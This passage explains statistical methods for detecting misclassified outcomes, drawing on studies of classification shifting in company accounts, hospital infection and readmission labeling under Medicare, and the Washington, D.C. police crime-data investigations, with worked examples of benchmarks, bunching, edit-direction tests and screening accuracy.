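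UK listed companies moved from national rules to international standards (IFRS) in 2005, which gave them more freedom in how they presented non-recurring items. Malikov and colleagues' slope went from −0.161 to −0.498 after the change, and *Managing earnings using classification shifting* also reports more misclassification of expenses. But the later period includes the financial crisis, when more companies may have been selling assets. Companies on London's junior market did not have to switch until 2007, so comparing the two markets in 2005 and 2006 could help separate the effect of the rules from that of the economy.

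Narrowing a category has drawbacks. In 2014, US rule makers limited discontinued operations to more significant disposals, so results from other businesses being disposed of now counted as core. Most of the statistical evidence of shifting through discontinued operations disappeared, but Kang, Lin and Yeung (2018), in *Where is the Line?*, found that core earnings became noisier and analysts' forecasts less accurate.

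Two larger changes will soon take effect. IFRS 18, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in 2024, applies to financial years starting on or after January 1, 2027. It requires companies to sort income and expenses into operating, investing, financing, income tax and discontinued operations, and to report operating profit. Most companies will report rent from investment property under investing and keep a gain on selling a factory under operating.

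Companies must also restate the previous year and reconcile it with the figures they first published, so researchers will have two versions of each company's 2026 results, both covering the same business activity. They could apply a revenue benchmark to the original version, then check whether the companies that beat it by the most had to move the most income out of operating results. A large reclassification would not prove manipulation, since the old rules may have allowed the original classification.

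IFRS 18 does not define "unusual" costs, so managers can still leave restructuring costs out of the adjusted profits they publicize. But they will have to explain these management-defined performance measures in an audited note and reconcile each one to a standard total. From 2027, researchers could test whether the exclusions grow when a company would otherwise just miss its target. They could also compare the note with earlier press releases to see which measures companies dropped once auditors had to check them.

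The US rule, ASU 2024-03, will require public companies to divide expense lines such as production and administrative costs into components that include inventory purchases, employee pay and depreciation. It covers annual periods beginning after December 15, 2026. *Income Statement Expense Disaggregation* (Blann and Moon, 2025) provides a baseline by measuring how much of this detail companies gave before the rule.

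The new detail could separate a relabeled cost from a real cut. If the toy company moves 3 of wages from core expenses to the plant closure line, total wages stay the same. If it really cuts wages by 3, total wages fall. Companies can apply the rule without restating earlier years, so for many the first such comparison will be between 2027 and 2028.

Requiring more detail in accounts can also give companies a new reason to relabel costs. Mohanram, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Does Financial Information Presentation Format Matter?*, studied the effects of China requiring companies to show research spending on its own line. Reported research spending rose in a way that suggested companies had relabeled administrative costs as research. A researcher who compares accounts before and after 2027 will need a measure that doesn't depend on the labels, such as total payroll or the number of research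 staff.

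## Comparing labels with those expected for similar cases

McVay's benchmark predicts one total for each company. Hospital records allow a closer comparison because they include each patient's label and facts such as age, diagnosis and previous illnesses. An investigator can use these facts to estimate how often honest reporters would give a hospital's patients a certain label, then check whether the hospital gave it less often.

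### Expected and observed labels

The investigator first needs a group of reporters with little reason or opportunity to reclassify, such as hospitals that auditors check closely. A regression on their cases estimates the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the label. The investigator then applies this regression to each patient at the hospital being tested and adds up the probabilities to get the expected number of labels.

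Suppose a hospital treats 200 infections. It labels 40 as hospital-acquired, which counts against it, and 160 as present on admission. At honest hospitals, 30% of infections are hospital-acquired, so the expected number is 60 and this hospital is 20 short. For n cases that each have probability p, the standard error of the count is √(np(1 − p)), which is about 6.5 here. The shortfall is therefore about 3.1 standard errors.

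Now suppose that honest hospitals label 20% of infections among nursing home residents as hospital-acquired, because many residents arrive already infected, and 40% among other patients. At an average hospital, half of the infected patients come from nursing homes, which gives the overall rate of 30%. At the hospital under test, 160 of the 200 infected patients come from nursing homes. The expected number of infections labeled hospital-acquired is then 0.2 × 160 + 0.4 × 40 = 48, or 24%.

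| | Average patients | This hospital's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30% | 24% |
| Expected number | 60 | 48 |
| Observed number | 40 | 40 |
| Shortfall | 20 | 8 |
| Standard error | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Shortfall in standard errors | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Honest hospitals that would fall this far short by chance | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |

The hospital's labels are the same in both columns. Case mix, meaning the kinds of patients a hospital treats, decides whether they look suspicious.

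Even with the right case mix, this standard error assumes that honest hospitals differ only by chance, but they also differ in ways that no formula captures. If honest hospitals' true shares typically vary by 5 percentage points around the expected 30%, the standard error rises from 6.5 cases to about 11.9, and a shortfall of 20 cases is only 1.7 standard errors. An investigator should therefore measure how widely shares vary within the honest group.

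### Infections labeled "present on admission"

In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati studied how hospitals label infections among patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare used to pay for treating an infection even if the patient caught it in the hospital. One study they cite found that a hospital's margin on an intensive care patient could be more than eight times higher if the patient caught such an infection.

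In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying for certain preventable infections acquired in the hospital. It still paid for infections that were "present on admission", which usually meant that the hospital had detected them within 48 hours. Whether Medicare or the hospital paid therefore depended on a label that the hospital chose.

Bastani and colleagues compared states rather than labels before and after the rule, because Medicare claims had not recorded the distinction before then. By 2008, 26 states had their own systems for reporting harm to patients. They counted a state as strict if its system required at least two of the following: a number identifying the patient's record or bill, a detailed description of the event, and its cause. Eight states qualified: Connecticut, Florida, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and South Dakota. These systems did not pay hospitals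 for good results, but states could audit hospitals and fine them for deliberate misreporting.

The data cover 921,537 hospital stays in 2009 and 2010 and two kinds of infection, one from catheters in large veins and the other from urinary catheters. The rates below come from the study's raw counts:

| | Strict states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 230,794 | 690,743 |
| Infections present on admission, per 1,000 stays | 6.6 | 8.5 |
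| Hospital-acquired infections, per 1,000 stays | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Hospital-acquired share of infections | 11.4% | 8.4% |

If the strict states' share applied elsewhere, hospitals there would have labeled about 731 of their 6,390 infections as hospital-acquired, but they labeled 538. The shortfall of 193 is about 3.5 standard errors, allowing for uncertainty in the strict states' share. But the share would also be lower if more patients in the other states arrived infected, so Bastani and colleagues analyzed the two rates separately.

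They argue that hospitals in strict states should have caused fewer infections, because they scored better on most measures of care. These hospitals also did better on time-sensitive tasks, which suggests that they would detect more infections within the 48 hours. Strict states should therefore have had more infections labeled present on admission and fewer labeled hospital-acquired, but they had fewer of the first and more of the second. Sicker patients in the other states could explain the higher rate of infections on admission there, but those patients should also have acquired more infections in the hospital, and the other states had fewer infections labeled hospital-acquired.

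### The instrumental-variable method

The first regression compared how often the "present on admission" label was used in strict states and other states. It controlled for the patient's age, illnesses and previous infections, the neighborhood, and how aggressively the hospital billed. Strict states had 1.21 fewer such labels per 1,000 stays.

Hospital-acquired infections needed a different method, because a state might have adopted strict rules because its hospitals infected many patients. Strict states would then report more of these infections even if hospitals everywhere were equally honest. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a state has strict rules but is otherwise unrelated to the infections its hospitals report. The study used three indices of government spending, taxes and labor regulation as instruments.

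The method first uses the indices and the controls in a regression to predict whether a state is strict. A second regression relates the hospital-acquired label to that prediction instead of to the state's actual rules, so it uses only the differences in strictness that the indices and controls can predict. By this method, strict states had 0.52 more hospital-acquired labels per 1,000 stays.

The three indices predicted strictness well, and a test found no sign that they produced conflicting results, but the test could miss a fault they all share. For example, richer states with larger governments may have better hospitals. Bastani and colleagues point out that this would reduce hospital-acquired infections in strict states and make their estimate too low. But hospitals in those states might also test patients for infection more often, which would raise the number of infections they report.

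To estimate the number of mislabeled cases, the study ran a separate "present on admission" regression for each kind of infection and multiplied the differences by the 6.9 million Medicare stays a year in the other states. This gave 10,817 infections (1,561 bloodstream and 9,256 urinary), or 18.5% of the infections that those states reported as present on admission. The extra cost to Medicare was about $200 million a year, mostly from the bloodstream infections, whose cost has a 95% confidence interval of $2.2 million to $989 million.

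### What the 18.5% depends on

The study's model can be written with two equations:

present-on-admission reports = P(1 − a − b) + Hc

hospital-acquired reports = H(1 − c − d) + Pa

*P* is the rate at which patients arrive infected, and *H* is the rate at which they catch an infection in the hospital. Hospitals label a share *a* of the arriving infections as hospital-acquired and fail to report a share *b*. They label a share *c* of the infections caught in the hospital as present on admission and fail to report a share *d*. The reclassification rate is *Hc*, and the concealment rate is *Hd*.

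If P is the same in both groups of states and hospitals in strict states detect arriving infections at least as well as those in the other states, only reclassification can explain the 1.21 extra reports. If P differs, the contradiction shows only that hospitals in the other states either reclassify more or hide more.

Bastani and colleagues call 18.5% a conservative estimate because they assume that hospitals in strict states never mislabel infections and are no better at detecting them than hospitals in other states. Waikar (2019), in the Stanford business school article *Why Hospitals Underreport the Number of Patients They Infect*, presents it as an upper limit, "as many as 18.5%". Neither description holds if patients in one group of states were more likely to arrive infected than patients in the other.

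There are reasons to doubt that the patients were comparable. Those in the other states had about 39% more urinary catheter infections on record from the previous six months. The study controls for this, but the patients may also have differed in ways that don't appear in the claims. The model also assumes that whatever raises a patient's risk of arriving with an infection raises the risk of getting one in the hospital by the same proportion. That may not be true of someone who has lived with a catheter for months.

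The totals give another reason for caution. Reclassifying a hospital-acquired infection as present on admission doesn't change the total number of infections. But after adjustment, the other states had 1.21 more infections present on admission per 1,000 stays than strict states and only 0.52 fewer hospital-acquired ones, a net increase of 0.69. Either more patients arrived infected, and the 18.5% estimate is too high, or the hospitals caused many more infections. The second explanation would require an increase equal to about 80% of the hospital-acquired rate that strict states reported, but the measured differences in care were mostly small. For instance, hospitals removed urinary catheters promptly after surgery for 87.8% of patients in strict states and 85.6% elsewhere. The 0.69 figure combines estimates from two methods and could be due to chance, so it weakens the 18.5% estimate but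 doesn't refute it.

The result also depends on how a strict state is defined. Bastani and colleagues tried seven other definitions based on what hospitals had to report. Strict states had fewer infections labeled present on admission under all seven, but the difference in hospital-acquired infections was not statistically significant under two. Neither of those two definitions required information that identified the patient, and that information may be what makes an audit easy.

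Earlier reviews of medical records had different results on how common mislabeling was. One at the University of Michigan found that 18 of 80 urinary infections were wrongly labeled as present on admission, while a national review of a few hundred records found very little mislabeling.

None of this shows that the mislabeling was intentional, and Bayati told Waikar that the study did not test whether it was. The 17 hospital staff the researchers interviewed described several ways to mislabel an infection by mistake. The coders who fill in claims have no medical training and rely on doctors' notes, which are often incomplete. Doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics without ordering the test that would show when the infection began. Billing software may also fill in the diagnosis that pays more, leaving the coder to correct it.

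### Ranking reporters for audit

Bayati suggested auditing hospitals with a high ratio of infections present on admission to hospital-acquired ones. The invented hospital's ratio is 4, compared with 2.3 for an honest hospital with average patients and 3.2 for an honest one with the same patients as the invented hospital. Ranking hospitals by the raw ratio would send auditors to those that treat many nursing home residents. The study itself recommends adjusting the ratio for patients' risk.

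Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, developed a way to make such a ranking fair to reporters with different cases. Their main example is private insurers that Medicare pays more for enrollees with more diagnoses, so the incentive is to use a label too often. Each insurer chooses the reported rate d that maximizes:

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

R is the payment, d* is the true rate and c is the cost of departing from it. The "gaming deterrence parameter", λ, measures how reluctant the insurer is to exaggerate. If the payment equals d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, the best choice is to exaggerate by 1/(2λ). Chang and colleagues give an example with two insurers:

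| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to exaggerate, λ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate among its own enrollees | 5% | 12% |
| Exaggeration | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Rate it would report for insurer 2's enrollees | 17% | 13.7% |

Insurer 1 exaggerates more, but insurer 2 reports the higher rate because its enrollees are sicker. The reported rates alone give only a lower limit on λ, calculated by assuming that every reported diagnosis is false. The limits are 5 for insurer 1 and about 3.7 for insurer 2, so using them to compare the insurers would wrongly rank insurer 2 as exaggerating more.

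The last row of the table gives the right order because both insurers label the same people. Chang and colleagues treat the reporter as a cause of the label, much as a medical trial treats a drug as a cause of recovery. They fit a model that predicts the label from the facts of the case and the identity of the reporter. For each pair of reporters, they use the model to predict how both would label the same cases, then average the difference. The reporters that would apply the label most often go to the top of the audit list.

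A ranking needs less information than an estimate of how much each reporter exaggerates, because the true rate cancels out when one prediction is subtracted from another. For insurer 2's enrollees, the two predictions differ by 3.3 points. Insurers 1 and 2 might be exaggerating by 5 and 1.7 points, by 10 and 6.7, or by 3.3 and zero, but insurer 1 ranks first in each case. Errors in the estimated difference also leave the ranking unchanged, as long as they don't change the sign of the difference. However, the ranking cannot show whether anyone is cheating, because small errors would put someone at the top even if every reporter were honest.

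The method has demanding assumptions. Reporters must face the same payments and the same kind of cost for exaggerating, differ only in λ, and never report less than the truth. The recorded facts must be accurate and include everything that affects both the true label and which reporter handles the case. Every reporter must have some chance of receiving every kind of case. The method counts any remaining difference between reporters as gaming, so it cannot distinguish a hospital that detects more illness from one that invents it.

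Chang and colleagues first tested their causal method on simulated data with 20 reporters and 500 cases each. When case mix differed strongly between reporters, auditing the seven reporters chosen by the best version of the method caught, on average, 86% of the five worst offenders. A method that looks for unusual cases caught 52% with seven audits, and random choice would catch 35%. The worst offenders in the simulation had the healthiest patients, so ranking reporters by raw rates did worse than chance once the differences in case mix were large enough. When reporters had the same case mix, the method that looks for unusual cases did slightly better than the causal method. The simulated data were designed to satisfy the causal method's main assumptions, so the results don't show how it would perform if important facts were missing.

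The Medicare case study used 37,893 patients and treated each state as one reporter. It predicted diabetes diagnoses in 2019 from demographic details and diagnoses in 2018, then compared the resulting ranking of states with 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of how common for-profit providers were, which fits the suspicion that such providers exaggerate more. But the largest correlation was only 0.294, with a p-value of 0.036, and about five of the 104 statistics would reach p < 0.05 by chance even if none were related to the ranking.

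The case study shares a flaw with McVay's benchmark. If providers in a state exaggerated diagnoses in 2018, their patients would look sicker than they were, and the extra diagnoses in 2019 would seem normal. An auditor would do better to predict the label from facts that providers cannot easily exaggerate, such as laboratory results.

### Did hospitals relabel returning patients?

Since October 2012, Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days. The program first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. A return counts only if the hospital bills it as an inpatient stay, but the hospital can keep the patient "under observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* notes that observation patients commonly stay in ordinary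 wards and that their care is often indistinguishable from inpatient care.

Himmelstein and Woolhandler (2015), in *Quality Improvement*, argued that hospitals were relabeling patients to avoid the penalties. They calculated that 36% of the claimed fall in readmissions between 2010 and 2013 was a shift to observation. *Readmissions Observation and Improving Hospital Care* (The Health Care Blog, 2016) summarizes an analysis by Noel-Miller and Lund, who found large increases in observation at the hospitals where readmissions fell most.

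*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., 2016) reached the opposite conclusion from data on 3,387 hospitals. Between 2007 and 2015, readmissions for the three conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8%, while observation stays after discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. But observation stays were already rising before Congress created the program in 2010, and the trend did not change significantly at that point. Hospitals with larger increases in observation stays did not have clearly larger falls in readmissions (correlation −0.03, p = 0.07).

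That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Hospitals averaged about 25 patients a month with these conditions. If the study compared April 2010 with October 2012, as its description suggests, chance alone would typically shift the measured change in a hospital's readmission rate by about 11 percentage points. Rates fell by an average of about 3 points over that period, so chance could hide a real link with observation.

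In a letter replying to the study by Zuckerman and colleagues, Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016) objected that readmissions had fallen by 3.7 points while observation stays had risen by 2.1. Zuckerman and colleagues had suggested that observation stays rose because hospitals were unsure which inpatient stays Medicare's auditors would accept. Woolhandler and colleagues argued that such confusion was unlikely to keep growing for years while hospitals gave up billions in payments.

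Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, recalculated the readmission rate with observation stays included. They compared the period before the program with the period after penalties began, for the three penalized conditions and for others:

| Change in 30-day returns, in percentage points | Inpatient stays only | Observation counted among returns | Observation counted among first stays and returns |
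|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized conditions | −1.48 | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| Other conditions | −1.13 | −0.42 | −0.76 |
| Difference | −0.35 | −0.31 | +0.10 (not significant) |

Counting patients who return and are placed under observation halves the fall for penalized conditions. It also shrinks the fall for other conditions, so the difference between them hardly changes. The difference disappears only when the calculation includes people whose first stay was under observation. Such stays became much more common for the other conditions, and these patients were less likely to return, so the last column may partly reflect a change in case mix.

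*Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023), by many of the same researchers, tested whether the penalties had caused the increase in observation stays. These stays rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of hospitalizations for the penalized conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for a comparison group. After penalties began, the extra increase for penalized conditions was only 0.02 percentage points a month.

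Payment audits are a better explanation, because they applied to all conditions. Auditors were refusing to pay for short inpatient stays that they thought hospitals should have billed as observation. They identified $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013, while readmission penalties came to $521 million in 2022. Wright and colleagues add that relabeling a stay as observation can reduce its payment by more than 75%, so hospitals would lose more by relabeling systematically than they would save in penalties. But this argument compares totals, and a hospital deciding about one patient would compare the payment lost on that stay with the penalty avoided by having one fewer readmission.

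The two sides were partly answering different questions. Relabeling accounts for about half of the measured fall in readmissions, but there is little evidence that the penalties caused most of the relabeling. A hospital that moved patients to observation to satisfy auditors would have looked better on readmissions even if the penalties played no part in its decision.

Changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses also exaggerated the improvement. In 2011, Medicare raised the number of diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim from 9 to 25. Patients then looked sicker, which raised the expected number of readmissions and made the actual number look better. Sabbatini and colleagues cite studies that attribute half to two-thirds of the fall after the program's announcement to this change. They used only the first nine diagnoses in their own analysis to avoid this problem.

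The penalties are still in force. They will cover sepsis from fiscal year 2030, according to *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The Hospitalist's *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* reports that CMS would probably need new authority from Congress to count observation stays as readmissions.

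## Confirming a suspicion with thresholds, edit records and audited samples

Comparing hospitals' labels requires a good prediction of what an honest hospital would report, and one missing fact about the patients can make that prediction wrong. Other checks need less modeling. An investigator can count the results just short of a target and just past it, or see whether people edit records toward the target more often than they edit similar records that nobody monitors. The most direct check is to draw a random sample and have reviewers classify it again without seeing the original labels. All of these checks would help in Washington, D.C., where several investigations since August 2025 have not settled how much wrong labels lowered the published crime figures.

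### Too many results just past the target

A company that misses its target by a cent is probably much like one that beats it by a cent, so the number of companies should change smoothly across the target. A dip just below it and a pile-up just above suggest that some companies found a way across. Economists call this pile-up bunching. In this invented example, 40 companies crossed:

| Earnings compared with the target | Companies, if none crossed | Companies reported |
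|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 cents short | 100 | 100 |
| Less than 1 cent short | 110 | 70 |
| Less than 1 cent past | 120 | 160 |
| 1 to 2 cents past | 130 | 130 |

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, looked for this pattern around zero in US companies' net income. They divided each company's income by its market value, sorted the results into narrow bands, and compared each band's count with the average of the two beside it. In the example, the band just short of the target should contain (100 + 160) / 2 = 130 companies but contains 70, a gap of 60. If these bands are a small part of the whole sample, the standard error is about √(70 + 260/4), or 11.6, so the gap is more than five standard errors. The gap is larger than the 40 companies that crossed because those companies also raise the average of the neighboring bands. An investigator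 can avoid this by fitting a smooth curve to bands further from the target.

Burgstahler and Dichev found too few small losses and too many small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies facing a small loss managed to report a profit, and that 8% to 12% of those facing a small fall in earnings avoided reporting one.

Critics have proposed innocent causes for the break. Durtschi and Easton (2005) argued that scaling earnings, by dividing them by share price, could help create it because investors price loss-making companies differently. Suppose one company earns 5 cents on a $10 share and another loses 5 cents on a $2 share. The scaled profit is 0.5% and the scaled loss is 2.5%, so the small loss no longer falls in a band next to zero. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2007) pointed out that taxes draw profits toward zero, while large special charges push losses away from it. Burgstahler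 and Chuk (2015) replied that scaling and sample selection do not explain the break. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) found that it had disappeared after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US reporting rules. This is hard to explain if scaling or taxes caused the break, since both continued.

Even a real break doesn't show how the companies crossed the target. Classification shifting cannot have produced Burgstahler and Dichev's result, because it leaves net income unchanged. An investigator looking for classification shifting would have to test core earnings for a break, then check whether companies just past the target also have unusually large special items, as McVay did with forecasts.

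Results can cluster just inside a limit because of real improvement, reclassification or both. English emergency departments had four hours to treat a patient and then discharge, transfer or admit them, and many patients left just before the limit. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used this bunching to estimate that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. They also found a 14% reduction in deaths, so much of the improvement was real. But doctors also admitted more patients to wards, which ended the measured wait. Some of those patients needed a bed, but doctors may have admitted others only to meet the target. To find possible cases, an investigator could look for patients whom a hospital admitted in the last few minutes before the limit and sent home soon afterward.

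### What investigators have established in Washington

The Metropolitan Police Department publishes a daily count of nine kinds of felony. Officers can sometimes record an event as a lesser offense that the count leaves out, such as unlawful entry instead of burglary. In August 2025, President Trump took temporary control of the department and alleged that officials had manipulated its figures. Federal prosecutors and the House Oversight Committee opened investigations, and the department conducted its own.

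The strongest evidence about particular labels comes from the department's 554-page internal report. According to The Washington Times (2026), investigators found that Captain George Donigian had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", which the daily count excludes. Donigian admitted labeling crimes improperly and blamed extreme pressure from senior officers. Commander Michael Pulliam reclassified 157 offenses but told investigators he did so for accuracy. The investigation linked 19 officers to misconduct, 13 of whom faced possible dismissal.

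Apart from Donigian's admission, most of these claims remain disciplinary allegations. Newsday (2026) reported in late July that 11 of the 13 were still on leave and two had left the department. According to Police1, the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, told reporters that the internal report would stay private and that he had confidence in the crime figures.

Whether the pressure came from the top is disputed. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), an interim report by the Republican majority's staff, relies on interviews with eight commanders. It alleges that the chief, Pamela Smith, humiliated and transferred officers who brought bad numbers, and pushed them to classify crimes as offenses that the department does not publish. One commander said they had classified a shooting that hit nobody as assault with a dangerous weapon, but an executive assistant chief insisted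 that it was endangerment with a firearm, an unpublished offense. Another had noticed officers recording burglary calls as unlawful entry and theft.

The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) uses the same eight interviews to argue the opposite. It quotes a commander who had felt no pressure to downgrade crimes. Another, the one who had noticed the burglaries, explained that a district hiding crime would lose officers, because the chief would send them elsewhere. The first commander also thought that most endangerment cases would once have been classified as unlawful discharge of a firearm, an even lesser offense. If so, the newer category took few cases from assault. The majority had not released the full transcripts when the Democrats replied, so outsiders couldn't judge which side had quoted the commanders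 more fairly.

US Attorney Jeanine Pirro's staff reviewed almost 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges* (2025), Pirro concluded that officers had misclassified "a significant number" of the reports, which made crime look lower than it was. But she decided that the conduct "does not rise to the level of a criminal charge", Fox News reported.

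According to FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, which relies on The Washington Post's account, a draft memo from Pirro's office called fear of Smith the main cause of the misclassification. The memo also recorded witnesses' claims that officers had purposely downgraded crimes for years before Smith became chief. The Democrats cite much smaller numbers from a leaked draft, in which prosecutors identified ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon. They also identified six wrongly classified endangerment cases, but none of these should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon.

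Smith denies manipulating the statistics. In a farewell speech, she said, "never will I ever compromise my integrity for a few crime numbers". According to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, she did not speak to the internal investigators, who criticized her treatment of subordinates but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. The House majority still alleges that she at times directed commanders to manipulate the figures, and it asked for the internal records in the House Oversight Committee's April press release, *Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation* (2026).

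Crime could have fallen while downgrading made the fall look larger. All eight commanders testified that crime had dropped since 2023, and homicides, which are difficult to hide, have fallen every year since then.

### Which way the edits run

Counts such as Donigian's 360 and Pulliam's 157 don't show how unusual the changes were. Police classifications often change for good reasons. A witness may withdraw a story, or a video may show that a reported robbery was a theft. Commanders described such changes as routine, and many lower the offense. An investigator therefore needs an estimate of how often honest edits lower the offense.

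One way to get a baseline is to look at offenses that the published count leaves out. Suppose a department's records contain 200 edits that switch a case between a published offense and a similar unpublished one, and 150 of them move the case out of the published count. The records also contain 200 edits that switch a case between a more serious and a less serious unpublished offense, such as felony assault and simple assault, and 120 of those lower the offense.

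| | Lowered the offense | Raised the offense | Share lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that cross into or out of the public count | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Edits between unpublished offenses | 120 | 80 | 60% |

The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.6, so chance is unlikely to explain it. To estimate how many edits are suspicious, the investigator can start with the upgrades, which make the figures look worse. In the unwatched categories, officers downgraded 1.5 cases for every one they upgraded. If nobody blocked upgrades, the 50 upgrades in the watched categories should come with about 75 honest downgrades, which leaves another 75 unexplained.

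The standard error also assumes that the edits are independent. If one captain made most of them, the pattern may reveal much more about that captain than about the department. The investigator should count each editor's changes separately and check their timing, for example whether downgrades become more common just before a crime briefing.

The comparison can also fail for innocent reasons. Detectives may investigate published felonies more thoroughly, find more mistakes in the first reports, and so downgrade more of those felonies. Two unpublished offenses that get about as much detective work as the published felonies would make a better comparison than two that officers rarely look at again.

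Washington's police department has had the records for such a test but hasn't used them. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) describes Mark43, the software officers use to file reports. Authorized users could change the offense on an approved report without a second approval, and the software did not notify the reporting officer or their supervisor. Mark43 logged who made each edit, but no unit routinely reviewed the logs. The department had also closed its independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it. That unit worked outside the patrol chain of command and could return reports when the offense didn't match the officer's description of events.

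Some of the edits had a legitimate purpose, such as correcting details for federal reporting. Others may have broken the rules even if the new label was correct, because department policy bars supervisors from changing the classification in another officer's report, according to FOX 5 DC's *Several DC police leaders face termination amid crime data probe, Post reports*.

Investigators can also compare edits from before and after April 2026, when the department restricted who could edit records. If improper edits were common, downgrades should have fallen more than upgrades. The effect may be small, though, since officers had known for months that investigators were looking at their edits.

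An edit log cannot reveal a label that was wrong from the start. One commander told House staff that Smith required senior officers to discuss certain offenses before anyone classified them, so a downgrade at that stage would leave no edit. The log also would not show a crime that never received its own report. In August 2025, a supervisor told a dispatcher to record calls about three separate burglaries under a single number, thinking they concerned one event. The dispatcher questioned the instruction and the department corrected the record, but no routine check would have caught the mistake.

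### Ratios and independent counts

Ratio checks can find some of the labels that were wrong from the start. Suppose a city records 1,000 simple assaults and 500 aggravated ones, a ratio of 2. If officers instead record 100 of the aggravated assaults as simple, the counts become 1,100 and 400, and the ratio rises to 2.75. But the ratio also rises, to 2.5, if there are 100 fewer aggravated assaults. The total distinguishes the two cases, because it stays at 1,500 after relabeling but falls to 1,400 after a real improvement.

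Washington's figures for 2026 show why such a check needs the unpublished categories. The Metropolitan Police Department's *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) compares the period up to March 24 with the same period in 2025:

| Offense | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 31 | 11 |
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | 162 | 225 |
| Robbery | 338 | 243 |

The number of these assaults per homicide rose from about 5 to about 20. The divergence continued through June. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026) reports that aggravated assaults rose 45% in the first half of the year while homicides fell 41%. Gun assaults rose only 13%.

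This resembles the reversal that McVay looked for in company accounts. Officers who had been downgrading assaults may have stopped once investigators arrived, which would raise the published count without any extra violence. But assaults may also have increased, or officers may have started choosing the more serious label to protect themselves. In February 2026, the department introduced mandatory training on classification, which could have changed honest labels too. If relabeling explains the whole increase of 63 assaults, the lesser offenses should have fallen by about 63 from what they would otherwise have been. The daily count doesn't include those offenses, so it can't show whether they did.

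Another option is to compare police figures with a series from another source, but the two must count the same things. For 2025, the department's system shows 126 homicides and the FBI's shows 116, and the inspector general considers both correct under their own rules. The department follows the D.C. criminal code and uses the date the crime was reported. The FBI uses its own offense definitions and the date of the crime. It also counts victims instead of incidents and includes cases from other agencies, such as the transit police.

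The FBI figure counts victims and includes more agencies, which should make it higher, but it is ten lower. Differences in definitions or dates must have more than offset those two effects. The two systems could differ on well over ten cases, because cases missing from one series can cancel out cases missing from the other.

Assaults are even harder to compare. When an attacker uses pepper spray, D.C. law may treat the crime as a simple assault, while the FBI requires police to report it as an aggravated assault. An analyst who compared the two sets of figures without knowing this could mistake a difference in the rules for downgrading.

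Operators, not police officers, record emergency calls, so the calls can serve as an outside check on crime reports. The inspector general recommended comparing the two periodically, but the department declined, arguing that operators are not trained in the criminal code and that officers learn more at the scene. The inspector general replied that a mismatch would not by itself count as an error but could point to missing or improperly altered reports. The department's objection is a good reason not to expect every call to match its report, but comparisons between districts or periods can still be useful. If operators keep using the same categories, a large, sudden drop in how many of a district's burglary calls become burglary reports is worth examining.

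The Democrats cite other outside evidence that crime fell, including emergency room visits, gunshot sensors and surveys of residents. Gunshot injuries could help check a reported fall in shootings, but they can't help detect thefts that were reclassified as "taking property without right".

### What a flag is worth

Checks like these can still flag more honest reporters than dishonest ones. Suppose an investigator screens 1,000 units, which might be hospitals or police precincts, and 5% of them reclassify. The screen catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

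| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassify | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Of the 130 flagged units, 35 are guilty, so the screen's positive predictive value (the share of its flags that are correct) is 27%. It is low because there are 19 honest units for every guilty one, so even a modest false positive rate produces many false flags. If 20% of the units reclassified outcomes, the same screen would flag 140 guilty units and 80 honest ones, and 64% of its flags would be correct.

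The flag is still useful for choosing which units to audit, since it raises the chance of finding a guilty one from 5% to 27%. A second screen with the same error rates would keep about 25 of the guilty units and 10 of the honest ones, raising the guilty share to about 72%. But this works only if the two screens' errors are unrelated. A precinct with an unusual kind of theft might fail both an edit test and a ratio test for the same innocent reason.

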